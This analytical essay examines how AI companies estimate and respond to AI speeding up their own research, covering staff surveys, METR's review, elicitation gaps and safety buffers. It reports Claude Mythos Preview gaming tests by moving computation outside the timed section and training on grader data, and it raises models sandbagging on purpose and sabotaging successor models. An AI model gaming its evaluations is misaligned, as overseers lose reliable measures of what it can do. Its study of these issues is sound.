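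Google's version works better for a capable model that is not yet widely used, because it prompts an assessment before the company comes to depend on the model. But it relies on Google being able to measure stealth. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review from the research group GovAI, calls the definition notably vague and notes that it is unclear which tests would show whether a model has reached the level. Reliance and access are easier to establish, because a company can look up what permissions its models have.

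### Too little time to adapt

Realized acceleration best fits the danger that governments and companies will lose time they need to pass laws, fix software and prepare defences. They lose this time only when AI actually progresses faster, so a powerful model that nobody uses does not reduce it.

However, the relevant pace is the industry's. Suppose the leading company is progressing at the baseline pace and a rival one year behind it is going twice as fast. The rival's realized acceleration is 2 from the start, but the best model in the world improves at the baseline pace until the rival catches up a year later. The frontier then moves at double speed. A single company's speedup therefore leaves society less time mostly when that company is at or near the front.

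Anthropic's 2024 test was well suited in one respect to the danger that AI progress outpaces legislation, because it tracked improvement in the world's most capable model, whoever had made it. The test didn't consider what caused the improvement, but that matters less here. If progress doubles because companies bought more chips, legislators have just as little time as if AI had done the research. The cause still matters because a speedup from AI may lead to further speedups, while one from spending may end when the money runs out.

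A test of whether models can replace researchers would miss much of this danger. METR (2026) made this point in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR ultimately agreed, partly because of later evidence, but objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of large acceleration well before full automation.

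The obvious safeguard against having too little time to prevent the risks is to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model by six weeks. But a delay by one company gives the rest of the world little extra time if its rivals keep going.

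In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that included limits on how fast AI improves itself. He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that it didn't go far enough, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concluded that the two countries would probably have to slow down together. If that is right, one company's trigger can't do much about this danger beyond giving others an early warning.

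### Which safeguard fits which trigger

The table matches each danger with the safeguard that addresses it most directly and the trigger that best tracks it.

| Danger | What drives it | Main safeguard | Trigger that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, or misuse by insiders | What the model could do in someone else's hands | Security for the weights and limits on internal access | Potential acceleration |
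| Loss of oversight | How much work models do without human checks | Logging, monitoring and human review | The extent of internal use |
| Sabotage of successor models | Reliance and access, if the model has some ability to deceive | Monitoring, restricted permissions and code review | Internal use, above a minimum level of ability |
| Too little time to adapt | The actual pace of progress across the industry | Slowing down, preferably together | Realized or expected acceleration |

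Outsiders need developers to disclose both what a model could do and how it is used. A government that wants to prevent theft needs to know that a strong model exists, even if its developer hardly uses it. To judge how much time it has, a government also needs figures on use and on the pace of progress. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* argues that policymakers should start with this second kind of information, by demanding more data from companies on how far they have automated their research.

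Anthropic's disclosure rules already combine capability and use to some extent. Its risk reports must cover an unreleased model that it uses internally if it has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. At a minimum, this includes any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Disclosure can speed up rivals, which would work against the purpose of slowing down. When METR assessed acceleration at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers go faster. But METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Revealing how much a company has sped up seems much safer than revealing its methods.

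Slowing down can also mean delaying either the use of a model or its creation. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, which delays use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. Anthropic's six-week delay postpones the next model itself, so it holds back potential as well as use. Only this second kind of delay gives a company more time to secure a model before it exists and can be stolen.

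### Use can grow faster than safeguards

The best objection to this mapping is that it ignores how long safeguards take to build. A company can increase its use of a model within days by giving the agents more chips or permissions. If it starts building monitoring only once use is high, it may go months using the model heavily without proper monitoring.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company finished on October 6, almost three months ahead of its target date. The work still took more than seven months, longer than the six months in which Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew sharply.

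Security takes longer to put in place. In May, Anthropic set a goal for its most ambitious security projects. In October, more than five months later, it reported a prototype of what its main workflows and infrastructure would look like under extreme security practices, but it had not yet put that protection in place.

This objection is strong, and it changes how to use the table. The evidence in the right-hand column shows that a danger has already arrived, and by then it is too late to start building a safeguard that takes half a year. Monitoring of internal use should be ready before use grows, so a company has to start building it based on what its models could do or on a forecast. Weight security requires forecasting even further ahead, because a thief could steal the weights as soon as training ends.

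Starting early risks adding protection before it is needed, but the harm from that mistake varies a lot between safeguards. Logs of what AI agents do are useful even if no dramatic speedup comes, so a false alarm wastes little. Level 4 security is much harder to justify on a shaky estimate because it would slow the company's own research. Anthropic's policy leaves room for a compromise, noting that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that require less demanding versions of the same safeguards.

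A company that has started work on safeguards too late can still delay its model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the delay was meant to give researchers time to develop new protections, and that Amodei was prepared to extend it if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

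## How do companies estimate a model's potential to speed up research?

Companies estimate potential acceleration indirectly, because no test measures it directly. They usually choose some research tasks, run the model on them with tools, compare its results with those of human experts, and then use the task results to estimate how much the model could speed up a whole research programme. Every step requires judgment, and the last requires by far the most.

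Anthropic, which has described its tests in detail, used them mainly to show what a model could not do. A model that fails at work any junior researcher can do cannot replace a junior researcher, and it probably can't double the pace of AI progress either. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a few set tasks cover only part of a researcher's job, so the method gave clear answers only while models kept failing.

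### Choosing the tasks

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, describes two internal suites of research tasks.

The engineering suite has six problems. The model must speed up kernels (small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a chip), forecast a time series, speed up the training of a small language model, train a controller for a four-legged robot, write a compiler for an unusual programming language, and build software that helps a weaker model do better at a text-based task. The research suite consists of scaled-down versions of projects by Anthropic's researchers, plus exercises from training materials for alignment research (how to make AI systems behave as intended). Anthropic also tested the model on 45 bug-fixing problems that would each take an engineer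 more than an hour.

A computer can score most of these tasks, for example by timing a program or counting the tests it fails. It can't easily grade a decision to abandon a research idea, or a three-week project that changes direction twice, so the suites leave out much of what researchers do. Someone also has to decide how much each task counts. In the research suite, Anthropic gives more weight to better-made tasks and ones that cover crucial skills.

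### Running the model with tools

Anthropic gives the model tools and refines the prompts by studying the model's failures. It runs each test 30 times and usually reports the best score. The best score is a reasonable measure of what a model could do, since a company could also run 30 attempts and keep the best, but only if someone can tell which attempt is best. That is easy for a program judged on its speed and much harder for a research idea.

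The estimate depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. On the kernel problem, Claude Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic took this as a sign that its current tools were holding the model back. Testers therefore have to decide how much work on tools is enough, because they will underestimate the model's potential if they stop too early.

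Test runs can also go wrong. Anthropic later found a bug that had limited its models to 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) at a time, even those that could handle a million. It reran the tests on Claude Opus 4.6, and the new scores did not change its conclusions. In April 2026, it caught a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheating in two ways it had not seen before in these tests. In one test, the model moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. In another, it found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded such runs and had people check the top scores.

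Claude Opus 4.6 also helped debug the software for its own tests, under time pressure. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for that model but acknowledged that a model with its own goals could influence the tests meant to measure it.

### Comparing the results with experts

Anthropic interprets a score by estimating how long a human expert would need to match it. On the kernel problem, a 4x speedup represents about one hour of expert work, 200x about eight hours, and 300x about forty. Because the estimate rises fivefold between 200x and 300x, a small error in the scale matters a lot.

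The table gives the scores that Anthropic published in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, is the predecessor of Opus 4.6.

| Task and measure | Mark to reach | Expert time for that mark | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels, best speedup | 300x | 40 hours | 252x | 190x (427x with the experimental scaffold) | 399x |
| Time-series forecasting, error | below 5.3 | 40 hours | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
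| Language-model training, average speedup | above 4x | 4–8 hours | 16.5x | 34x | 51.9x |
| Four-legged robot, highest score | above 12 | 4 hours | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Compiler, complex tests passed | 90% | 40 hours | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Research suite, overall score | 0.6 | not given | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

With the standard scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than its predecessor on three of these six measures, although Anthropic considered it an upgrade in almost all respects. Scores like these are too noisy to rank two similar models, let alone to show how much each would speed up research.

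The scale also has an upper limit. On language-model training, the expert's solution achieved a 4x speedup, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 34x. Anthropic does not estimate how long an expert would need to reach 34x, so the result shows only that the model exceeded the expert's 4x.

### When the tests filled up

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the research suite's mark by 0.004. The suite's designer judged that a model scoring below that mark could not match an entry-level researcher. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had also passed most of the marks in the engineering suite. Anthropic decided to discontinue that suite because it could no longer rule anything out.

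The model narrowly failed the bug-fixing test, solving 21.24 of the 45 problems on average when it needed more than 22.5. That test was meant for a lower level of ability, yet the model passed most of the harder ones, so the levels were evidently less orderly than the policy assumed.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview missed only the compiler mark in the table. Anthropic reported the model's scores for comparison with earlier models but did not use them to decide whether it had met the research threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second risk report, notes that the best task-based tests were saturated and that Anthropic was noticeably less sure of its conclusion on automated research.

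Anthropic said in February that it might write harder tests. But a task that takes an expert several weeks is expensive to design, and someone has to pay experts to do it before a model's score can be interpreted. Anthropic thought that measuring how its models affected real work might be cheaper and more accurate.

### Asking the staff

Because the task suites were saturated, Anthropic based its February decision mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether there was more than a 50% chance that three months of work on scaffolds and tools would turn Claude Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. This question about potential is hard to answer because it depends on tools that nobody had built yet.

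Eleven people said this was unlikely, three thought it likely with the extra work, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't said it was unlikely. Several had given other answers that fitted poorly with a yes, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported a final result of none out of 16.

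Anthropic deliberately included people in general research and infrastructure roles in its survey, whereas earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of its models. Either choice can distort the result, because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model have little basis for judging it. In a 2025 survey on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had asked only seven researchers, none of whom thought the model could do all of a junior researcher's work.

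Staff also said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguity, did not understand the organisation's priorities, and struggled to revise its plans when it got new information. Several respondents nonetheless thought it had enough "raw power" for entry-level work, since it sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day with some help. These limitations are weak evidence that potential acceleration is low, because a model that does a week's work in a day under supervision could speed up research a great deal without replacing anybody.

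As well as collecting opinions, Anthropic looked at how staff used the model for coding and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher could have done easily. Even so, it called its case that the model was below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. Anthropic said in its February announcement that it would have liked to rely less on this subjective judgment.

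Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic could release the model under its existing safeguards, but argued that Anthropic's system for making such decisions had broken down and that the company now relied on "vibes". He thought every other company's system was worse.

### METR's review of the February risk report

Later in February, Anthropic relied on the same survey in the risk report that rated the danger of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet perform like an entry-level researcher and so was far from able to automate all of Anthropic's AI research. Since Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, it concluded that the model was far from automating those too. It also estimated, with low confidence, that its models had improved at a steady rate over the previous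 year.

In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR accepted this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. METR had seen Anthropic's unpublished survey questions, and its most serious objection to the survey concerned the answer options. The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low, Anthropic would still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

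METR also doubted that the respondents could judge such things accurately. In its own randomized trials, software developers had misjudged how AI affected their work. It was especially sceptical that people could estimate how well a model they had used only briefly might perform, at best, with better tools.

METR rated some other problems with the survey as minor. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff in the first line that their answers would help to rule the next safety level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which could nudge people towards low estimates. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so if any of the eleven others misread the question, nobody corrected them. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think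 that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

METR also treated the small sample as a minor issue, and was probably right to do so. Anthropic expected a model at the threshold to get many positive answers from staff in most parts of the company. If most staff would have answered yes, a sample of 16 would almost certainly have included several of them. But five people did answer yes in the first round, so the result depends more on the follow-up conversations than on the sample size.

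One of those five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but had counted the missing answer as a no. METR objected that this was not an accurate summary. It expected Anthropic to correct the summary and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolds, because the risk report had left out the word "modest". METR therefore dropped two objections from an updated version of its review, but it also published the original and recommended reading that one. Its main objections remained in both.

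Anthropic also gave METR private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of internal use and results from an index that combines many benchmarks. METR found this meaningful but still needed outside evidence to agree that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Claude Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. A company wouldn't have evidence from public use for a model it had just finished.

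METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also asked for earlier signs of acceleration, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and in spending on different research inputs.

Anthropic's April survey on Claude Mythos Preview, which came out before METR's review, had 18 participants. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolds. This time Anthropic did not follow up, though it suspected the numbers would fall if it did. It concluded that the results were consistent with the model not being a replacement. Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Mythos The System Card* that the company should have asked whether the results ruled out the model being one, and he thought they did not. He has a point, because the results fit either answer, so the conclusion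 depends on which one the company assumes at the start.

Anthropic based its April decision mainly on its daily experience with the model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, talked with employees, observed their work, and judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, and instead published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial with four factual errors and corrected each only after the user questioned it.

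### From tasks to the pace of research

The last step is to estimate how much faster the whole research programme would go. In February, Anthropic largely skipped this step by assuming that a model unable to replace researchers could not speed up research dangerously. METR disagreed, arguing that if AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, AI progress could be massively faster even though the researchers would still have jobs.

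Anthropic had considered a similar question in April, when it asked whether Claude Mythos Preview might greatly speed up research through a few narrow abilities. It thought this unlikely. It argued that so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that AI could cause a dramatic speedup only by replacing many senior researchers or by being extraordinarily good at some core part of the work. It expected the second case to be obvious to its staff. This expectation is the weakest part of the argument, since Anthropic later told investors that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration only afterward.

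Anthropic is right that a very high score on one kind of task can overstate a model's potential to speed up research. For example, a ten-week project might involve four weeks of writing code and analysing results, four weeks of waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, and two weeks of deciding what to try. If a model makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, that part shrinks to 0.4 weeks and the project takes 6.4 weeks, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the model did the coding and analysis instantly, the project would still take six weeks, a speedup of about 1.7 times.

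METR's scenario becomes plausible once the model also shortens the wait for experiments. If it designs experiments that need half as much computing time, the project takes 0.4 + 2 + 2 = 4.4 weeks and goes about 2.3 times as fast, even though people still make every decision about direction. The same coding ability can therefore produce a speedup above or below 2, depending on how well the model uses scarce chips, which a timed coding test does not measure.

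Research also usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, so Anthropic expects that doubling the pace of progress would take "far more than a doubling" of staff or hourly productivity if nothing else changed.

Models also tend to perform worse in real work than on clearly specified tests. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said it knew this pattern best from software engineering, and it gave less weight to high test scores when judging the model's usefulness in biology. It did not quantify this adjustment. For AI research, doing so would require observing people as they use the model.

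## Why can tests miss what a model makes possible?

A test shows what a model did with the prompts, tools, computing power and time that the testers gave it, and someone else may get much more out of the same model. Getting a model's best performance is called elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what a test gets from a model and what skilled, determined users later achieve. The gap affects staff surveys as well as task suites, because employees judge a model by the tools they have tried it with. If a company ties its safeguards to potential acceleration, a large gap means that it underestimates that acceleration and continues as before.

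In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its policy, Anthropic reported that some of its own evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques". These included best-of-N, which means letting a model try a problem several times and counting the best attempt, and chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking it to reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, and it began tracking such omissions. That judgment was probably right for the models of 2024, but the omitted techniques were easy to use and well known.

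Anthropic also admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late. The delay let its teams improve their elicitation, so Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The tests should be better as a result, but a model can go longer without being tested.

### Time, prompts and tools

Testers usually have days or weeks with a model, while its users have months. The effect of time alone is hard to measure because testers use their time to improve prompts and tools, so having less time leaves them with weaker tools. Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that METR's researchers took two to three engineer-weeks to tune scaffolds for two of the models in their study of the length of tasks AI can complete, and did less tuning for the rest. The researchers treated their results as reasonable lower bounds.

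Starace then measured how much the scaffold matters by running the same models with three scaffolds on the same questions from GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, one agent alternated between thinking and acting in a loop. The second made the model write a full plan before starting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. On the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 but by only 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

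The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 is 14 points. The simple loop also had slightly different tools, so some of the difference may not come from how the scaffolds organized the work. Still, a 14-point gap is large enough to change whether a model is judged to have passed a test.

Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. But among the three Claude models, the strongest gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions. A company therefore can't count on better models to close the gap between what its tests show and what a model makes possible.

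Some older estimates of the gain from better tools still circulate, but they are out of date because they describe early agents and the tools of that time. Pimpale and colleagues (2025), whose figures Starace cites, compared low and high elicitation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. It solved 33% of a standard set of bug-fixing problems with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain agent tasks, elicitation made a much bigger difference than the choice of model version.

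Anthropic's kernel test is the most telling example from AI research. With the experimental scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than its stronger successor, Claude Mythos Preview, did two months later. On this one task, better tools raised the old model's score about as much as switching to the new model would have.

Tests can also make a model look more useful than it is. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would reject about half of the code that recent agents wrote to pass a widely used set of coding tests. METR added that the scores overstate usefulness "without more elicitation or human feedback", so better tools might make some of the rejected code acceptable.

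### Computing power

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than published tests usually allow. The researchers worked mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. The table shows the average gain when the token budget rose from the top of the usual range to the expanded level.

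| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
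| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages are shaky because the uncertainty McFadyen and colleagues report around each is almost as big as the gain, and their FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The extra tokens added almost nothing on the two software benchmarks, which come closest to AI research. This is mildly reassuring, but testers already allow generous budgets for software, so it shows only that increasing a generous budget adds little. On a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the test measured only part of what they can do.

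Allowing repeated answers raised scores on all five benchmarks, including by 6 points on FrontierMath, 14 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 when it wasn't. In much of AI research, this feedback comes automatically, because running a program shows whether it is faster. A test that allows only one attempt will probably understate a model's value for that kind of work.

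More computing power can also worsen a model's results. Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes kept working after it had a good solution and introduced bugs late in the attempt.

Newer models make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A company that tracks its models over time by testing every generation on the same small budget may therefore underestimate each one by more than the last, and its scores would show slower progress than is really happening. Outsiders have far less computing power than the companies, so their tests probably underestimate progress even more.

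### Teams of agents

Tests mostly run one agent at a time, while Anthropic has tens of thousands working at once. In Starace's controlled comparison, a system with a planner, an actor and a rater beat a single-agent loop on the harder questions when Claude models filled the roles, but not when Google's or OpenAI's models did. A result for three roles is weak evidence about thousands of agents that share code and build on each other's experiments.

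McFadyen and colleagues studied a simpler arrangement, in which many copies of a model each make a short attempt instead of one copy making a long one. It worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on tasks where a model changes a computer environment step by step. Research is more like the second kind of task. Extra copies alone probably don't add much there, so the value of a large team depends on how well someone has organized it, and a quick test leaves out that organizing work.

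### Methods that come later

No test can include a method that nobody has invented yet. People keep improving tools after a model's release, and models now do some of this work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for weaker ones without changing the weaker models' weights. Builders that reasoned for longer made better scaffolds. The scaffolds helped GPT-5.4-mini more than Gemini-3.5-flash, which was already stronger. However, the test questions were mostly about what other people know or believe, which is far from AI research. On one benchmark, the best scaffolds worked by reducing the questions to a set of rules.

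Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a similar task, in which it had to build a scaffold to help Claude Haiku 3, a much older model, with a text-based problem. Opus 4.6's best score was 0.975, above the 0.9 that Anthropic equates with eight hours of expert work.

If this carries over to research, an old model's potential rises whenever a better model comes out, even though its weights haven't changed. This matters little to a company that will switch to the new model anyway, but more for copies of the old model that the company no longer controls.

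Asking a model to improve the scaffold has also failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers who were unhappy with their agents' work first raised the models' reasoning effort and studied the logs by hand, then asked Claude Fable 5 to fix the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and swapped rules without addressing the main problems. Some apparent elicitation gaps are real limits of the model, and the only way to find out is to keep trying.

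Models may also underperform in tests on purpose, a possibility that METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes checking for in OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Google's argument from equal effort

Google makes less allowance for the elicitation gap in AI research than in weapons, because it doubts that anyone else will work much harder on AI research than it does. It therefore treats its own progress in speeding up research as evidence of what its models can do.

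An AI company's researchers use its models on real projects all year, with large amounts of computing power and the best tools they can build. No test suite has comparable resources, and a suite can't include projects that take months.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that the resources for elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat scenarios. The review scores this part of OpenAI's framework at 75% and raises the question of what resources OpenAI assumes those actors have. That question is difficult, and Google's argument avoids it only if Google is the strongest user of its own models.

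The formula from the first section helps to show when the argument works. Solved for potential acceleration, it becomes:

P = 1 + (R − 1) / a

Suppose a company measures a speedup of R = 1.8 and knows that its adoption is between 0.8 and 1. The potential speedup P is then between 1.8 and 2, which is a useful estimate. If the company instead measures R = 1.2 and knows only that its adoption is between 0.05 and 0.2, P could be anywhere from 2 to 5. A company's own progress is therefore good evidence of potential only if it uses the model almost as fully as it could.

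Another problem with Google's wording is that it compares the effort that groups put into AI research, but the argument only works if they put equal effort into using the model for that research. A company's staff can work extremely hard on research and still do most of it themselves.

A rival with more computing power can get a bigger speedup from the same model without trying any harder. In the ten-week project from the previous section, a model that did the coding and analysis ten times as fast made the whole project only about 1.6 times as fast, partly because the experiments still took four weeks. Suppose a rival has enough chips to run them in one week, but still needs four weeks for coding and analysis and two for deciding what to try. Its project takes 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 weeks without the model and 0.4 + 1 + 2 = 3.4 weeks with it, so the model more than doubles the rival's speed. This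 objection isn't very serious for Google, which has more computing power than most of its rivals, but it would be for a small company that adopted Google's reasoning.

Restrictions are a bigger problem. A company that requires people to approve an agent's experiments, or limits what the agent can reach, gets less speedup than the model allows. A thief with enough chips would drop those rules. If P = 3 and the rules limit the company's adoption to 0.3, its speedup is 1.6, while a thief with adoption of 0.8 would get 2.6. Google's safeguards for models at its research levels include monitoring and "limiting affordances", which means restricting what a model can do. So the more carefully Google controls a model, the less we can learn from Google's own progress about what the model could do for someone without those controls.

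A company that limits its own use of a model for other reasons has the same problem. It may hold the model back because running it is expensive, or wait before using it for capabilities research, as Anthropic now does for 14 days. During the wait, the company learns nothing from its research about what the new model adds, so it has to rely on tests. Google's argument was supposed to help in that situation.

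Later discoveries are the hardest case, because a company's record can only reflect methods it has already used. Suppose Google assesses a model in December and finds a much better way to organize its agents in March. The gain will eventually show up in Google's progress, but the model had that potential all along, and so did any copy stolen in January. Google's rule for repeating an assessment after release depends on whether a new version of the model has meaningful new capabilities. A better scaffold for the same version does not clearly require a new assessment, although Google also reviews other evidence after release.

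A company's own progress is better evidence for raising an estimate of potential acceleration than for lowering it, because realized acceleration can't exceed potential acceleration. If Google's models have doubled the pace of its research, their potential acceleration is at least 2, whatever the tests show, but if they haven't, it could still be well above 2. Google's framework doesn't distinguish between fast and slow progress as evidence, so the company could cite slow progress as a reason to think a model is below a threshold.

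A company's own data can also be hard to interpret. METR had extensive access to non-public data when it assessed acceleration at Anthropic, but it found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it.

### Buffers and early alerts

Companies deal with the gap between test results and what a model makes possible mainly by setting an alert threshold below the dangerous level and acting when a test shows that a model has reached it. The distance between the two levels, called the safety buffer, has to cover whatever the test missed, plus any improvement before the next test.

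Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a test should give a warning while a model would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. It also said that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but thought numerical predictions might become necessary later.

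Google's alert thresholds also provide a buffer. Google may test more often or move the thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate, but its framework doesn't give a figure for how wide the buffer should be.

METR, which tests models for OpenAI and others, has used a buffer measured in time. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected the model's performance six months ahead, based on the pace of improvement over the past few years, to get a rough upper bound on what further development might bring. It also relied on OpenAI's assurances that METR had not missed any elicitation technique.

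Faster research uses up both kinds of buffer sooner. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that effective compute grew about 35x a year. At that rate it grows 5.9x (the square root of 35) in six months, so a sixfold buffer lasts about six months. If AI doubles the pace, that buffer lasts about three months, and so does METR's six-month projection, which is based on the old pace. Anthropic needed more than seven months to build its system for attacking its own biological-weapons safeguards, which is longer than either buffer lasts even at the old pace.

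AI research poses a special difficulty because the ability a company is watching for also shortens the time it has to respond. A biological-weapons ability, by contrast, can grow quickly without making other abilities grow faster. For AI research, a company should probably first set its buffer as a length of time, assuming the fastest pace of progress it thinks plausible, and then convert it into a test score.

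### What would show that a buffer is large enough

The most direct way for a company to check how much its tests miss is to take a model it tested a year ago, run the same tests with the best methods it has now, and see how far the scores rise. After doing this for several models, it should make the buffer larger than the biggest gap it found, with something added for methods it still hasn't discovered. A buffer based on the average gap would be too small for some models.

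The kernel test shows how badly a buffer can fail. Suppose Anthropic had set its danger level at 300x and its alert at 200x. That looks like a wide margin, since Anthropic equates 300x with forty hours of expert work and 200x with eight. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 190x with the standard scaffold, too low to set off the alert, but was far past the danger level with the experimental one. This happened on only one task, and Anthropic didn't use these marks as an alert. Still, a company relying on such a buffer would have had to find the better scaffold to learn that the model had passed the danger level.

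It would also help to report ability as a function of computing power, not as a single score, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. If the curve flattens well before the budget limit, a larger budget is unlikely to raise the score much. If it is still climbing at the limit, the company doesn't know how high the score could go. A better scaffold might start even a flat curve climbing again, so it would be worth giving a separate team several months and a large budget to try to beat the developer's own score. If the team closed no more than a small part of the buffer, that would be good evidence that the buffer is large enough.

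The company could also write down what it expects the next model to score and check the forecast when the model arrives, but forecasts of research speed have a poor record. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was far higher. These were forecasts of realized acceleration, and the forecasters had less information than a company has, but a buffer based on them would have been much too small.

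All of these checks need tests on which a stronger model still scores higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November on METR's tests of public models. If both parts of the title are right, companies need wider buffers than they did in 2024 and have less evidence for deciding how wide to make them.

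## How is acceleration that has already happened measured?

Analysts measure past acceleration by comparing how fast a company's models are improving now with how fast they improved before. They score each model on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, and plot the scores against the models' dates. They fit one straight line to the older models and another to the newer ones, then divide the new slope by the old one. The result includes the effect of extra chips and staff, so analysts also have to estimate how much of the speedup AI caused.

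### Dividing one slope by another

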